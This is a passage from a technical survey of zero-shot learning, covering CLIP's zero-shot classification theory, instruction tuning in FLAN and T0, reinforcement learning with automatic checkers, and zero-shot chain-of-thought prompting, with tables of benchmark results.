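The square bracket is the second of ESZSL's two regressions, with text embeddings in place of signatures. The first is unnecessary because W comes from a trained network. On the newer animal photographs, with the splits of Xian and colleagues and all 50 animals as possible answers, CAST scored 89.6% on seen classes and 46.2% on unseen ones, a harmonic mean of 60.9%. With only the unseen animals as possible answers, the calculated weights did about as well as training on two labelled photographs per class.

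Like ESZSL, CAST can use only the part of z that is a combination of the seen classes' embeddings. Heyden and colleagues measure the length of the remainder. Among the ten test animals, the blue whale had the longest remainder, and its calculated weights were the furthest from those of a classifier trained on photographs of the animal. They call the method image-free, and the calculation uses no images, but CLIP's text encoder learned from captioned pictures, probably including some of blue whales.

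Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, bring back attributes in order to explain CLIP's answers. Their method, EZPC, learns a grid that converts CLIP's embeddings into scores for thousands of named concepts, such as "has feathers". The score of a class is then a sum over concepts, so a user can check which ones contributed most. They trained the grid on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested with all classes as possible answers. Accuracy in percent, using a small version of CLIP, was:

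| Dataset | CLIP, seen | CLIP, unseen | EZPC, seen | EZPC, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 37.0 | 45.4 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 68.0 | 70.7 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| Birds | 46.8 | 48.1 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 51.3 | 54.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 |
| Places365 scenes | 35.0 | 37.5 | 33.9 | 36.6 |

In this kind of test, ESZSL had rarely recognised an unseen animal, but CLIP scored higher on the unseen classes than on the seen ones in every dataset. This is unsurprising because the split applied only to training the EZPC grid, and CLIP's pretraining had treated all the classes alike. The unseen classes may be a little easier. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) states the same limit for its own tests, where "unseen" refers to the data used to adapt CLIP, not to its pretraining.

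Adding possible answers can still lower CLIP's accuracy, even without a bias towards seen classes. Ozdemir and colleagues measured an accuracy of 38.7% on CIFAR-100 with only its own class names as possible answers, and 26.6% after they added the names of 100 ImageNet classes. Adding the same names to a list of bird species lowered accuracy only from 47.1% to 45.8%, probably because few of them were plausible names for the bird in the picture.

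## When words can stand in for labelled examples

CLIP's developers showed that a text description could replace labelled images on many datasets, but they had no theory of when it would work. The guarantees from 2009 and 2015 don't explain this, because they apply to models trained on labelled images of seen classes. Mehta and Harchaoui instead compare a CLIP-like classifier with an ideal one that has all the labels, and divide the gap into separate errors.

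### Two routes from a picture to a label

Let X be an image, Z a caption and Y a label. Mehta and Harchaoui use three probability distributions. P describes the images and labels in the test, Q describes the images and captions in pretraining, and ρ describes which captions the developer's prompts attach to which label. None of these distributions covers all three variables.

To deal with one class at a time, let r(Y) be 1 if the label is "zebra" and 0 otherwise, so that the average of r(Y) is the probability of a zebra. With unlimited labelled images, a developer could learn the direct predictor:

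η⋆(x) = E_P[r(Y) | X = x]

This is the probability that image x shows a zebra. A zero-shot classifier has to go through the caption, in two steps:

g_ρ(z) = E_ρ[r(Y) | Z = z]

η_ρ(x) = E_Q[g_ρ(Z) | X = x]

The first line, the probability of "zebra" given a caption, comes from the prompts. The second averages that probability over the captions that image x might have, using the distribution of captions given an image that the model learned in pretraining. Mehta and Harchaoui call η_ρ the indirect predictor.

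The two predictors agree under certain conditions. Suppose every test image has a caption that nobody has written down. Averaging first over labels and then over captions doesn't change the direct predictor:

η⋆(x) = E_P[ E_P[r(Y) | Z, X] | X = x ]

If the image and the label are independent given the caption, X can be dropped from the inner average:

η⋆(x) = E_P[ E_P[r(Y) | Z] | X = x ]

This is the indirect predictor, except that it has P where the zero-shot classifier has Q and ρ. The two predictors are therefore equal if captions relate to images as they did in pretraining and labels relate to captions as the prompts imply. The test images don't have to be typical of the pretraining images.

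Earlier theories of pretraining often assumed instead that the image and the caption are independent given the label. Mehta and Harchaoui consider this unrealistic, since a label as coarse as "cat" can't explain everything a picture and its caption share, such as a red sofa.

As in the tests of CLIP, only labelled images are withheld, so zebras need not be an unseen class.

### From probabilities to CLIP's scores

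CLIP doesn't calculate these averages, but its scores are related to them. Define the ratio

R(x, z) = Q(x, z) / (Q(x) Q(z))

which is how much more often image x and caption z occur together than they would by chance. If 10% of all captions mention stripes, but 90% of the captions for a particular image would, the ratio for that image and "striped" is 9. When the captions in the prompts have the same distribution as those in pretraining, the indirect predictor becomes

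η_ρ(x) = E_ρ[r(Y) R(x, Z)]

When classes are equally common, the predicted class is the one whose prompts have the highest average ratio R. Mehta and Harchaoui prove that a weighted dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding can approximate R to any accuracy if the embeddings are long enough. Averaging the embeddings of many prompts, as CLIP's developers did with their 80 templates, therefore approximates the average in the formula.

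Analysis of the training loss also supports this ratio. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Lin and Mei, 2025) studies SimCLR, which trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image with a loss like CLIP's. It shows that the logarithm of the corresponding ratio minimises this loss.

### Prompt bias

Suppose that captions contain only one of two words, "striped" or "plain", and that for one image pretraining gives "striped" a probability of 0.9. The developer's prompts treat every striped animal as a zebra and no plain animal as one. The zero-shot predictor gives

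0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90

Suppose that in truth 80% of striped animals and 5% of plain ones are zebras, and that the image holds no other clue. The right answer is

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

The gap of 0.175 comes from prompt bias, the mismatch between what the prompts imply about captions and labels and what is true of the test data. Here it does no harm, because both numbers favour "zebra". But for an image with a probability of 0.55 for "striped", the zero-shot predictor gives "zebra" a probability of 0.55 when the correct value is 0.46, so the prediction is wrong.

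More pretraining data would not close this gap, because the model's estimate of "striped" was already correct. Better prompts would close it, but measuring the bias requires captions with correct labels, which a developer in a zero-shot setting doesn't have.

### What the picture shows and the caption omits

Now suppose that 80% of striped animals are zebras and the rest are tigers, and that the prompts match these proportions. Captions still contain only the word "striped". The indirect predictor gives every striped animal a probability of 0.8 of being a zebra. The direct predictor can use the hooves or paws in the picture, so it gives 1 for the zebras and 0 for the tigers.

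Mehta and Harchaoui call this loss residual dependence, meaning that the image still carries information about the label once the caption is known. For one caption z, they measure it as

I(X; Y | z) = E[(S − 1)²], with S = P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) P(y | z))

where the average treats image and label as independent given the caption. If the picture adds nothing to the caption, S is always 1 and the measure is 0. In the example, S is 1.25 for hooves with "zebra", 5 for paws with "tiger" and 0 for the other two combinations, and the measure comes to 1.

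Their main theorem combines the two errors:

E[(η_ρ(X) − η⋆(X))²] ≤ 2 E[(g_ρ(Z) − g_P(Z))²] + 2B² E[I(X; Y | Z)]

Here g_P(z) is the true probability of the label given the caption, and B is the largest value r can take, in this case 1. The first term on the right is prompt bias and the second is residual dependence. In the tiger example, prompt bias is zero and the average squared gap is 0.16, while the bound is 2. No squared gap between two probabilities can exceed 1, so the theorem is more useful for identifying the sources of error than for predicting their size.

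Residual dependence could explain some of CLIP's failures. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was weak at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car, and photo captions seldom give counts or distances.

### Estimation error

The third error arises because a real model has only N image-caption pairs and M prompts from which to estimate the indirect predictor. Mehta and Harchaoui analyse two ways of doing this. One estimates the ratio R and averages it over the prompts, which is closer to what CLIP does. Its squared error is at most of the order of

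N^(−s/(s+1)) + 1/M + D

where s is at least 1 and is larger when R is smoother. The first two terms shrink as the data and prompts increase. D measures how far the captions in the prompts differ from those in pretraining, and it doesn't shrink.

Equal numbers of prompts per class can produce this mismatch. Suppose again that 10% of pretraining captions contain "striped" and the rest "plain", and that the prompts are "striped" for zebra and "plain" for everything else. If an image has a probability of 0.2 for "striped", dividing each word's probability by its caption frequency gives 0.2/0.1 = 2 for "striped" and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for "plain". Picking the higher ratio gives "zebra", although the indirect predictor's probability for zebra is only 0.2.

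The other method estimates the two steps of the indirect predictor separately. It avoids D, but its error may fall more slowly as the developer adds prompts. Both results are for kernel methods, which have a more complete theory than neural networks, so they don't predict how fast CLIP learns.

### Tests of the two errors

Mehta and Harchaoui first tested residual dependence on artificial data, in which each "image" and "caption" was a pair of random numbers. They varied how much the image revealed about the label beyond the caption, on a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping the relation between image and label fixed. They trained small networks on 10,000 image-caption pairs with CLIP's loss and with VICReg, which brings paired embeddings together without comparing them with mismatched pairs. As residual dependence fell towards zero, the accuracy of both networks approached that of the direct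 predictor. They drew the prompts from the true distribution, so prompt bias did not affect the results.

To study prompt bias, the researchers used ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions. In each of three 50-class tests, they replaced CLIP's usual templates with captions from other photographs of the same class and averaged the embeddings. About ten captions per class were enough to beat the 18 standard templates, and accuracy stopped improving at about 100. A ResNet-50 model gained almost 15 percentage points in one test.

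These captions are free of prompt bias because they come with correct labels, but somebody had to sort the photographs into classes to provide those labels, so the experiment is not zero-shot. The ResNet-50 model had also been pretrained on Flickr captions, so part of its gain may have come from a better match in style (the D term above).

### Prompts written by a language model

A developer without labelled captions can ask a language model to write some. Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *What does a platypus look like?*, asked GPT-3 questions like the one in their title and used its answers as CLIP's prompts. They asked five questions about each ImageNet class and collected ten answers to each, for 50 sentences in all. One was "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." A template has to suit every class, so it can't mention the eyes that distinguish tree frogs from other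 frogs.

They tried different questions for each dataset, and also three general questions for all of them. Accuracy in percent, using a large version of CLIP, was:

| Dataset | Hand-written templates | GPT-3, questions for each dataset | GPT-3, three general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.54 | 76.69 | 76.19 |
| Textures | 55.20 | 61.70 | 58.90 |
| Scenes | 69.31 | 73.31 | 72.74 |
| Aircraft | 32.88 | 36.11 | 36.69 |
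| Cars | 77.53 | 77.63 | 76.49 |
| Satellite images | 71.10 | 71.69 | 68.96 |
| Mean of 15 datasets | 73.43 | 74.80 | 74.15 |

Prompts generated from questions specific to each dataset did better than the templates on all 15 datasets, though the gain was less than one point on ten of them. Prompts from the three general questions did worse than the templates on cars and satellite images. The gains required no labelled images, but they depended on what GPT-3 had learned from text about frogs and aircraft.

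Pratt and colleagues also estimated how much each region of a picture contributed to the answer. With the generated prompts, the parts of an animal that they often mentioned, such as the tail of a schipperke (a small black dog), contributed more. But detailed prompts did not always improve accuracy. A similar method by Menon and Vondrick, which had a language model list each class's attributes in a fixed format, scored 75.00% on ImageNet, slightly below the hand-written templates.

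Mehta and Harchaoui repeated the experiment with smaller CLIP models and a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, generating up to 50 times as many prompts. On textures, two of the models gained nearly 20 points in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the first five. On flowers, the single template "a photo of a ___, a type of flower" often beat the generated sentences. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 prompts per class for flowers and aircraft and 60 for textures.

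The levelling-off fits the theory, in which more prompts reduce only the estimation error. But the theory couldn't have predicted which dataset would benefit, because Mehta and Harchaoui had no measure of prompt bias for either kind of prompt. They offer it as an explanation after the fact.

### Two other theories of CLIP

Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, concentrate on pretraining. They prove that encoders that come close to minimising the contrastive loss are approximately sufficient, meaning that the embedding keeps nearly all the information in one item that bears on its partner. Lin and Mei give an equivalent definition, which for an image encoder α is

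loss of information = I(X; Z) − I(α(X); Z)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An embedding that ignores the background of a photograph loses nothing if captions never mention backgrounds.

The theory of Oko and colleagues explains how a model can learn the link from image to caption. According to Mehta and Harchaoui, it assumes ideal prompts and test data for the link from caption to label, so prompt bias and residual dependence are both zero. Their own theory therefore covers a different part of the problem.

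Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*, did bound the error of the zero-shot classifier itself. They assume that an image and its caption share one of K hidden topics and are otherwise independent. When an ideal score would separate the topics perfectly, their bound is

error ≤ (C + 2) (ε + 2B exp(−γ/τ)) / log 2

B is now the batch size, ε is the pretraining loss minus the loss of the ideal score, γ is the margin by which the ideal score separates right pairs from wrong ones, and τ is CLIP's temperature. C is roughly K/B.

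Chen and colleagues conclude that larger batches are better because they reduce C. Mehta and Harchaoui object that the bound increases with batch size and may stay above zero even when pretraining is perfect. Each side is right about part of the formula, since larger batches reduce C, but C + 2 can't fall below 2 and the term 2B exp(−γ/τ) keeps growing. With CLIP's batch of 32,768 pairs and Chen and colleagues' illustrative values of γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the bound is above 8 even if ε is zero. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about CLIP at that batch size.

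Newer results avoid this problem. Lin and Mei's guarantee for SimCLR depends on the total number of training pairs but hardly at all on the batch size. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves bounds under which more wrong pairs can improve learning.

Mehta and Harchaoui also criticise Chen and colleagues' bound for not depending explicitly on the quality of the prompts. Chen and colleagues treat each prompt as a random text on the right topic. They extend the result to prompts that differ from the pretraining texts by a limited amount, but they still assume that the developer has matched each prompt to the right topic.

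### Prompts for language models

None of these theories explains how a language model answers a prompt by writing text. In Mehta and Harchaoui's theory, a prompt is a sample caption for one class on a fixed list. When GPT-3 translates a sentence, the prompt is the input, the training data need not contain a paired second view of it, and the answer can be any text. Prompt bias and residual dependence are defined through captions and labels, so they have no obvious equivalent when a model generates text.

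## Training on many tasks and testing on others, 2019 to 2026

Researchers trained attribute-based classifiers on some animals and tested them on others. Researchers working on text later split tasks in the same way, fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples of many tasks and then testing it on other kinds of tasks. How well this measures zero-shot learning depends on how much the new tasks differ from the training tasks.

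### Text classification as entailment

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, treated classification as textual entailment, a task that a model can learn from other data. In textual entailment, a model predicts whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. To classify a news story, their system uses the story as the premise and a sentence for each label, such as "this text is about sports", as the hypothesis. The label applies if the hypothesis follows. The same model can sort texts by emotion ("this text expresses anger") or by emergency ("the people there need shelter"), because a new label needs only a new sentence.

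Yin and colleagues ran two tests. In the partly unseen test, the model trains on labelled texts for some of the labels and must choose among all the labels, as in generalized zero-shot learning. In the fully unseen test, it gets no labelled texts for any label. Earlier work on text had mostly used the partly unseen test, which shows only whether a model that has learned to sort by topic can handle a few more topics.

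For the partly unseen test, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, on five of the ten topics in a collection of Yahoo questions. It scored 72.6% on the seen topics and 44.3% on the unseen ones. When first trained on MNLI, a large entailment collection, it scored 70.9% and 52.1%. The entailment system also chose a seen label over an unseen one only if the seen label's probability was higher by a margin of 0.05. Calibrated stacking had corrected the same bias toward seen labels in image classifiers.

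These are the scores in the fully unseen test, as accuracy for topics and as F1, a score out of 100, for the other two:

| Method | Topics | Emotions | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Wikipedia numbers, the 2008 dataless method | 28.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| BERT trained on Wikipedia articles and their categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| Three entailment models combined | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |

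The model trained on Wikipedia categories did best on topics but worse than the entailment models on the rest. Matching an encyclopaedia article to its category is much like matching a question to its topic, so the model's training resembled the topic test, though it included none of the test's labelled examples. *Uncovering Agendas* (2024) notes that many researchers later adopted the entailment approach.

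### FLAN

Yin and colleagues trained on data from one kind of task at a time. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google trained a model on dozens of tasks at once. They called the method instruction tuning and the model FLAN.

They collected 62 public text datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by task, such as translation, sentiment analysis or entailment. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn a labelled example into an instruction with an answer. A film review labelled "positive" might become the question "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", followed by the review, with "positive" as the answer. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by asking for a review with a given sentiment. For classification tasks, the prompt also listed the permitted answers, which reduces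 the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues had described.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on a mixture of the datasets, using at most 30,000 examples from each. They trained a separate version of FLAN for each group of test tasks. For example, they left every entailment dataset out of the mixture to test entailment, then started again without the translation datasets to test translation. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from any of that dataset's clusters.

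FLAN scored higher than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and higher than few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use the template that did best on each dataset's labelled development examples, so labels from the unseen task influenced the result. Wei and colleagues also report the average over all templates, which avoids this problem.

Instruction tuning helped most when an instruction was needed to explain the task. FLAN beat its untuned version on three of seven tests of common sense or of what a pronoun refers to, most of which only require finishing a sentence. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same examples without instructions, or with only the dataset's name in front. Both kinds of model did much worse than FLAN on the held-out tasks, so training on many tasks was not enough without the instructions.

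### T0

BigScience, an open research project, produced a similar model called T0 at about the same time. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, started from a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size. Their training and test data together covered 62 datasets and 12 tasks. They held out four tasks at once, so they could test one model on all four: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the best ending for a text, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

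Thirty-six people wrote the prompts, an average of about 12 per dataset. The researchers encouraged variety. For example, one prompt for a dataset of duplicate questions from Quora has the user say they are a site administrator and ask whether they can merge two posts. Sanh and colleagues report the median score over all the prompts for a dataset to avoid choosing prompts using test labels.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Here are four of them, together with a translation test that only Wei and colleagues ran. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for translation, which is a BLEU score. For FLAN they are averages over templates and for T0 medians over prompts:

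| Held-out test | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN's base model | FLAN | T0's base model | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (ANLI, round 3) | 34.5 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| Entailment (CB) | 46.4 | 82.1 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| Ending a story (StoryCloze) | 83.2 | 87.7 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| Pronouns (Winogrande) | 70.2 | 77.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.5 |
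| French to English | 21.2 | 39.2 | 7.2 | 35.5 | – | – |

Before tuning, T0's base model did about as well as guessing on all four of its tests. Tuning on other tasks raised its StoryCloze score from 49% to 95%. But on ANLI, where guessing is right a third of the time, T0 still got more than half of the answers wrong.

The small model, T0, was also less sensitive to wording. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE, another entailment test, with ten different prompts. Its median accuracy across nine of them was 53%, close to guessing. T0's median on the same test was 81%.

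### The effect of model size

Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of five sizes. Instruction tuning improved scores on held-out tasks for the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters but lowered them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

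T0 complicates this explanation, because it improved a great deal with only 11 billion parameters. Sanh and colleagues also report gains for a version with 3 billion parameters, but these were uneven. Its median accuracy was 85% on StoryCloze but 33% on the third round of ANLI, the same as guessing. They propose that the results disagree because T5 had learned to fill in missing pieces of text before it learned to predict the next token, and because the prompts for T0 were more varied. Neither group tested these reasons directly, but the size at which instruction tuning starts to help probably depends on the base model and the training data.

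### How different a held-out task is

The 40 seen animals and the ten unseen ones do not overlap, but the boundary between two tasks is a matter of judgement. Judging whether two questions mean the same thing resembles judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wei and colleagues thought these tasks were too similar and removed the paraphrase datasets from training whenever they tested entailment. Sanh and colleagues kept them in. They argued that a paraphrase requires each sentence to follow from the other, and one of them found almost no paraphrases among the entailments in two of the test sets. They also acknowledged that some of their question-answering datasets may contain questions about entailment or pronouns.

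*OPT-IML* (2022) describes a test with three levels of novelty. The first uses task categories absent from training. The second uses new datasets from categories the model trained on. The third uses new examples from training tasks, so good results there show only that ordinary supervised learning worked. The developers also measured how many examples in each pair of training and test tasks shared a run of 13 tokens.

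Removing even one dataset from training can have a very large effect. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the right continuation of a text, T0 had a median score of 33.7%. A version also trained on HellaSwag and the other datasets used to test GPT-3 scored 85.8%. The prompts caused part of T0's low score, since removing their instructions raised it to 57.9%.

Models can also do worse on a familiar task when the prompt is written in an unfamiliar style. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) presents more than 1,600 tasks and a test on unseen ones. Instruction-tuned models generally beat those without instruction tuning, but T0 was only slightly better than its base model, perhaps because its training prompts were written so differently. Each test prompt in this comparison contained a task definition and two solved examples, so the prompts were few-shot even though the tasks were unseen.

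In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) measured the effect of similarity between training and test tasks more directly. They instruction-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and calculated how far it scored above guessing. It did best on tasks from its training, less well on related ones, and worst on other kinds, such as mathematical word problems. They then trained four models with less and less exposure to entailment: one on the test task itself, one on a different entailment task, one on no entailment tasks, and one only on tasks that involve writing text. Scores fell as exposure decreased, but with only two test tasks the trend was not statistically significant. The instruction-tuned model solved no unfamiliar task that its base version could not already solve with examples in the prompt.

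He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, compared individual examples rather than whole tasks. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 1,600 tasks and tested it on 225 others, using embeddings to measure how similar each training example was to the test examples. The model's loss on the unseen tasks fell fastest when the most similar examples came first. Two runs started with the least similar examples. One switched to the most similar examples about halfway through, and its loss then fell further than the other's. He and colleagues conclude that the generalization is "not truly 'zero-shot'". They used the test set itself to order the examples, so the ordering explains how the training works but can't be used to prepare for unknown tasks. They ran the experiment only a few times, on one model.

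In a related experiment, He and colleagues found that scores on unseen tasks more than doubled after 160 training examples. The model probably learned to answer in the expected form, using abilities from pretraining, since so few examples seem unlikely to have taught it many new skills.

Variety in the training tasks matters too. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) used an artificial problem in which each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of symbols, which gave exact control over which instructions were new. The model learned to follow new rules after training on a varied enough set, even with very few examples of each. A more varied set of tasks may simply be more likely to include something similar to the test, which would make these results consistent with those of He and colleagues.

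Labelled examples remained useful even when models were given instructions. *InstructDial* (2022) reports that scores on unseen dialogue tasks rose with the number of training tasks, and rose significantly further when the training data included 100 examples of each test task.

### Practice with a checker

Instruction tuning is now only one stage of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Another stage uses human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then generates many answers, and training raises the probability of those the reward model scores highly.

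For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead. *ReSyn* (2026) describes how this works in reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), this suits computer code, database queries, mathematical proofs and the use of software tools, because a program can check whether the result is right.

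In a common version, the reward R of each attempt is compared with the others for the same question:

A = (R − average R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose that two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a value of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

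Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give partial credit to reduce this waste. For changes to existing software, the reward is the fraction of checks for the requested change that pass, or zero if the change breaks anything that worked before. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an old feature scores 0.

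A model trained this way is not new to the task, although one could argue that it still has no labelled examples because nobody has to show it a correct answer. The checker contains much of the same information as a label, and the model gains that information through repeated attempts.

### "Zero-shot" after post-training

Recent model reports describe this practice on a large scale. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi ran reinforcement learning on programming, general computer work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning for the larger of two models cost $2.6 million, and over the course of that training the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of adding new features to existing software, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes similar training on software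 engineering, general-purpose and command-line tasks, and *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) adds competition-style programming problems and web search.

If a DeepSWE prompt requests a feature and includes no solved examples, the score is zero-shot in the sense Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3. It would not be zero-shot under the rule Wei and colleagues set for FLAN, because the model has trained on other programming tasks. "Zero-shot" here describes the prompt, so a reader needs the list of training tasks to know whether the task itself was new.

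Practice on one set of tasks can still improve performance on others. Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, observe that the usual evidence for reinforcement learning is a higher score on a test with the same format as the training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks and tested it on six benchmarks. They checked that no training task came from any of them. The table leaves out the sixth, which is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3. The harness is the program that gives the model its tools and instructions:

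| Benchmark | How it differed from training | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new harness | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new harness | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The model improved on every benchmark, including those least like its training. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, so the model solved just four more of them. All the benchmarks involve working on a computer through code or commands, so they are new datasets and harder problems, but not a new kind of task. An earlier experiment by the same group is closer to the FLAN test. Training on office work, with no software engineering, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

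Skills can also carry over between less similar tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics, using a checker, with training on ordinary chat, using a reward model. The chat training improved mathematics and code almost as much as the mathematics training did. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker, and gains on open-ended questions required a reward model. The experiments covered single answers without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to long, multi-step tasks.

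Other results show that the gains can be narrow. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 1,516 artificial work environments. The pass rate in evaluation rose from 37.6% to between 38% and 41% within 40 steps and then levelled off, a gain too small to be statistically significant, while the reward on the training environments kept rising. In a separate experiment with supervised training on such environments, two weaker models lost between five and eight points on a test of recognising when none of the available tools is relevant. Every request in their training data had required them to change something, so they had never practised declining.

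## Prompts with and without examples, 2022 to 2026

Brown and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-3 did better on most tests when its prompt contained solved examples. By 2025, many models were as good at mathematics without examples, and some were better. In the meantime, researchers had found that a short instruction could make a model write out its reasoning, and developers had then trained models to reason without that instruction.

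### "Let's think step by step"

In early 2022, the standard way to get a language model to solve multi-step problems was chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example in the prompt includes a worked solution. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step."

Their procedure prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains the question and the sentence, and the model continues with a chain of reasoning. The second prompt contains everything so far plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program takes the first number in the continuation. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375. The second prompt is necessary because the model has no examples showing how to present its answer.

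Kojima and colleagues mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of arithmetic word problems:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0 | 48.7 |

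On GSM8K, adding one general sentence to the prompt gave most of the benefit of eight worked solutions. The sentence also raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Small models gained little. The sentence contains no arithmetic, so the large models must have learned to write out solutions in training, and the sentence only prompted them to do it.

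The gains were limited to certain kinds of problems. Accuracy hardly changed on two easier arithmetic sets and fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Asked what a person needs to get in shape, the model reasoned sensibly about exercise, diet and sleep, then chose three of the five options instead of one.

Some of the largest gains came partly from how the final answers were extracted. One test asked whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. The plain question scored 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the added sentence raised this to 91.4%. When Kojima and colleagues used the simpler phrase "The answer is" to get the final answer, the two scores were 53.8% and 87.8%, so the gain shrank from 79 points to 34. The same change barely affected the gains on MultiArith and GSM8K.

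### Other sentences, other examples

Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other sentences on MultiArith. These are some of the results:

| Text added after the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
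| (nothing) | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

Any text that encouraged reasoning improved scores, while irrelevant text did not. But scores varied by up to 33 points depending on which encouraging sentence the prompt used, a larger gap than the one between many pairs of models.

Accuracy also depended on which worked examples the prompt contained. Kojima and colleagues put examples from CommonsenseQA before arithmetic problems. On AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems that is multiple-choice like CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, it rose from 17.7% to 27.0%, far below the 88.2% reached with matching examples. The mismatched examples seem to have helped mostly by showing the answer format.

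### Worked examples and stronger models

Three years later, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, LLaMA3 and Gemma2 families, along with Ministral-8B, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took problems from GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and MATH, which has 5,000 high-school competition problems. In every prompt, with or without examples, they asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

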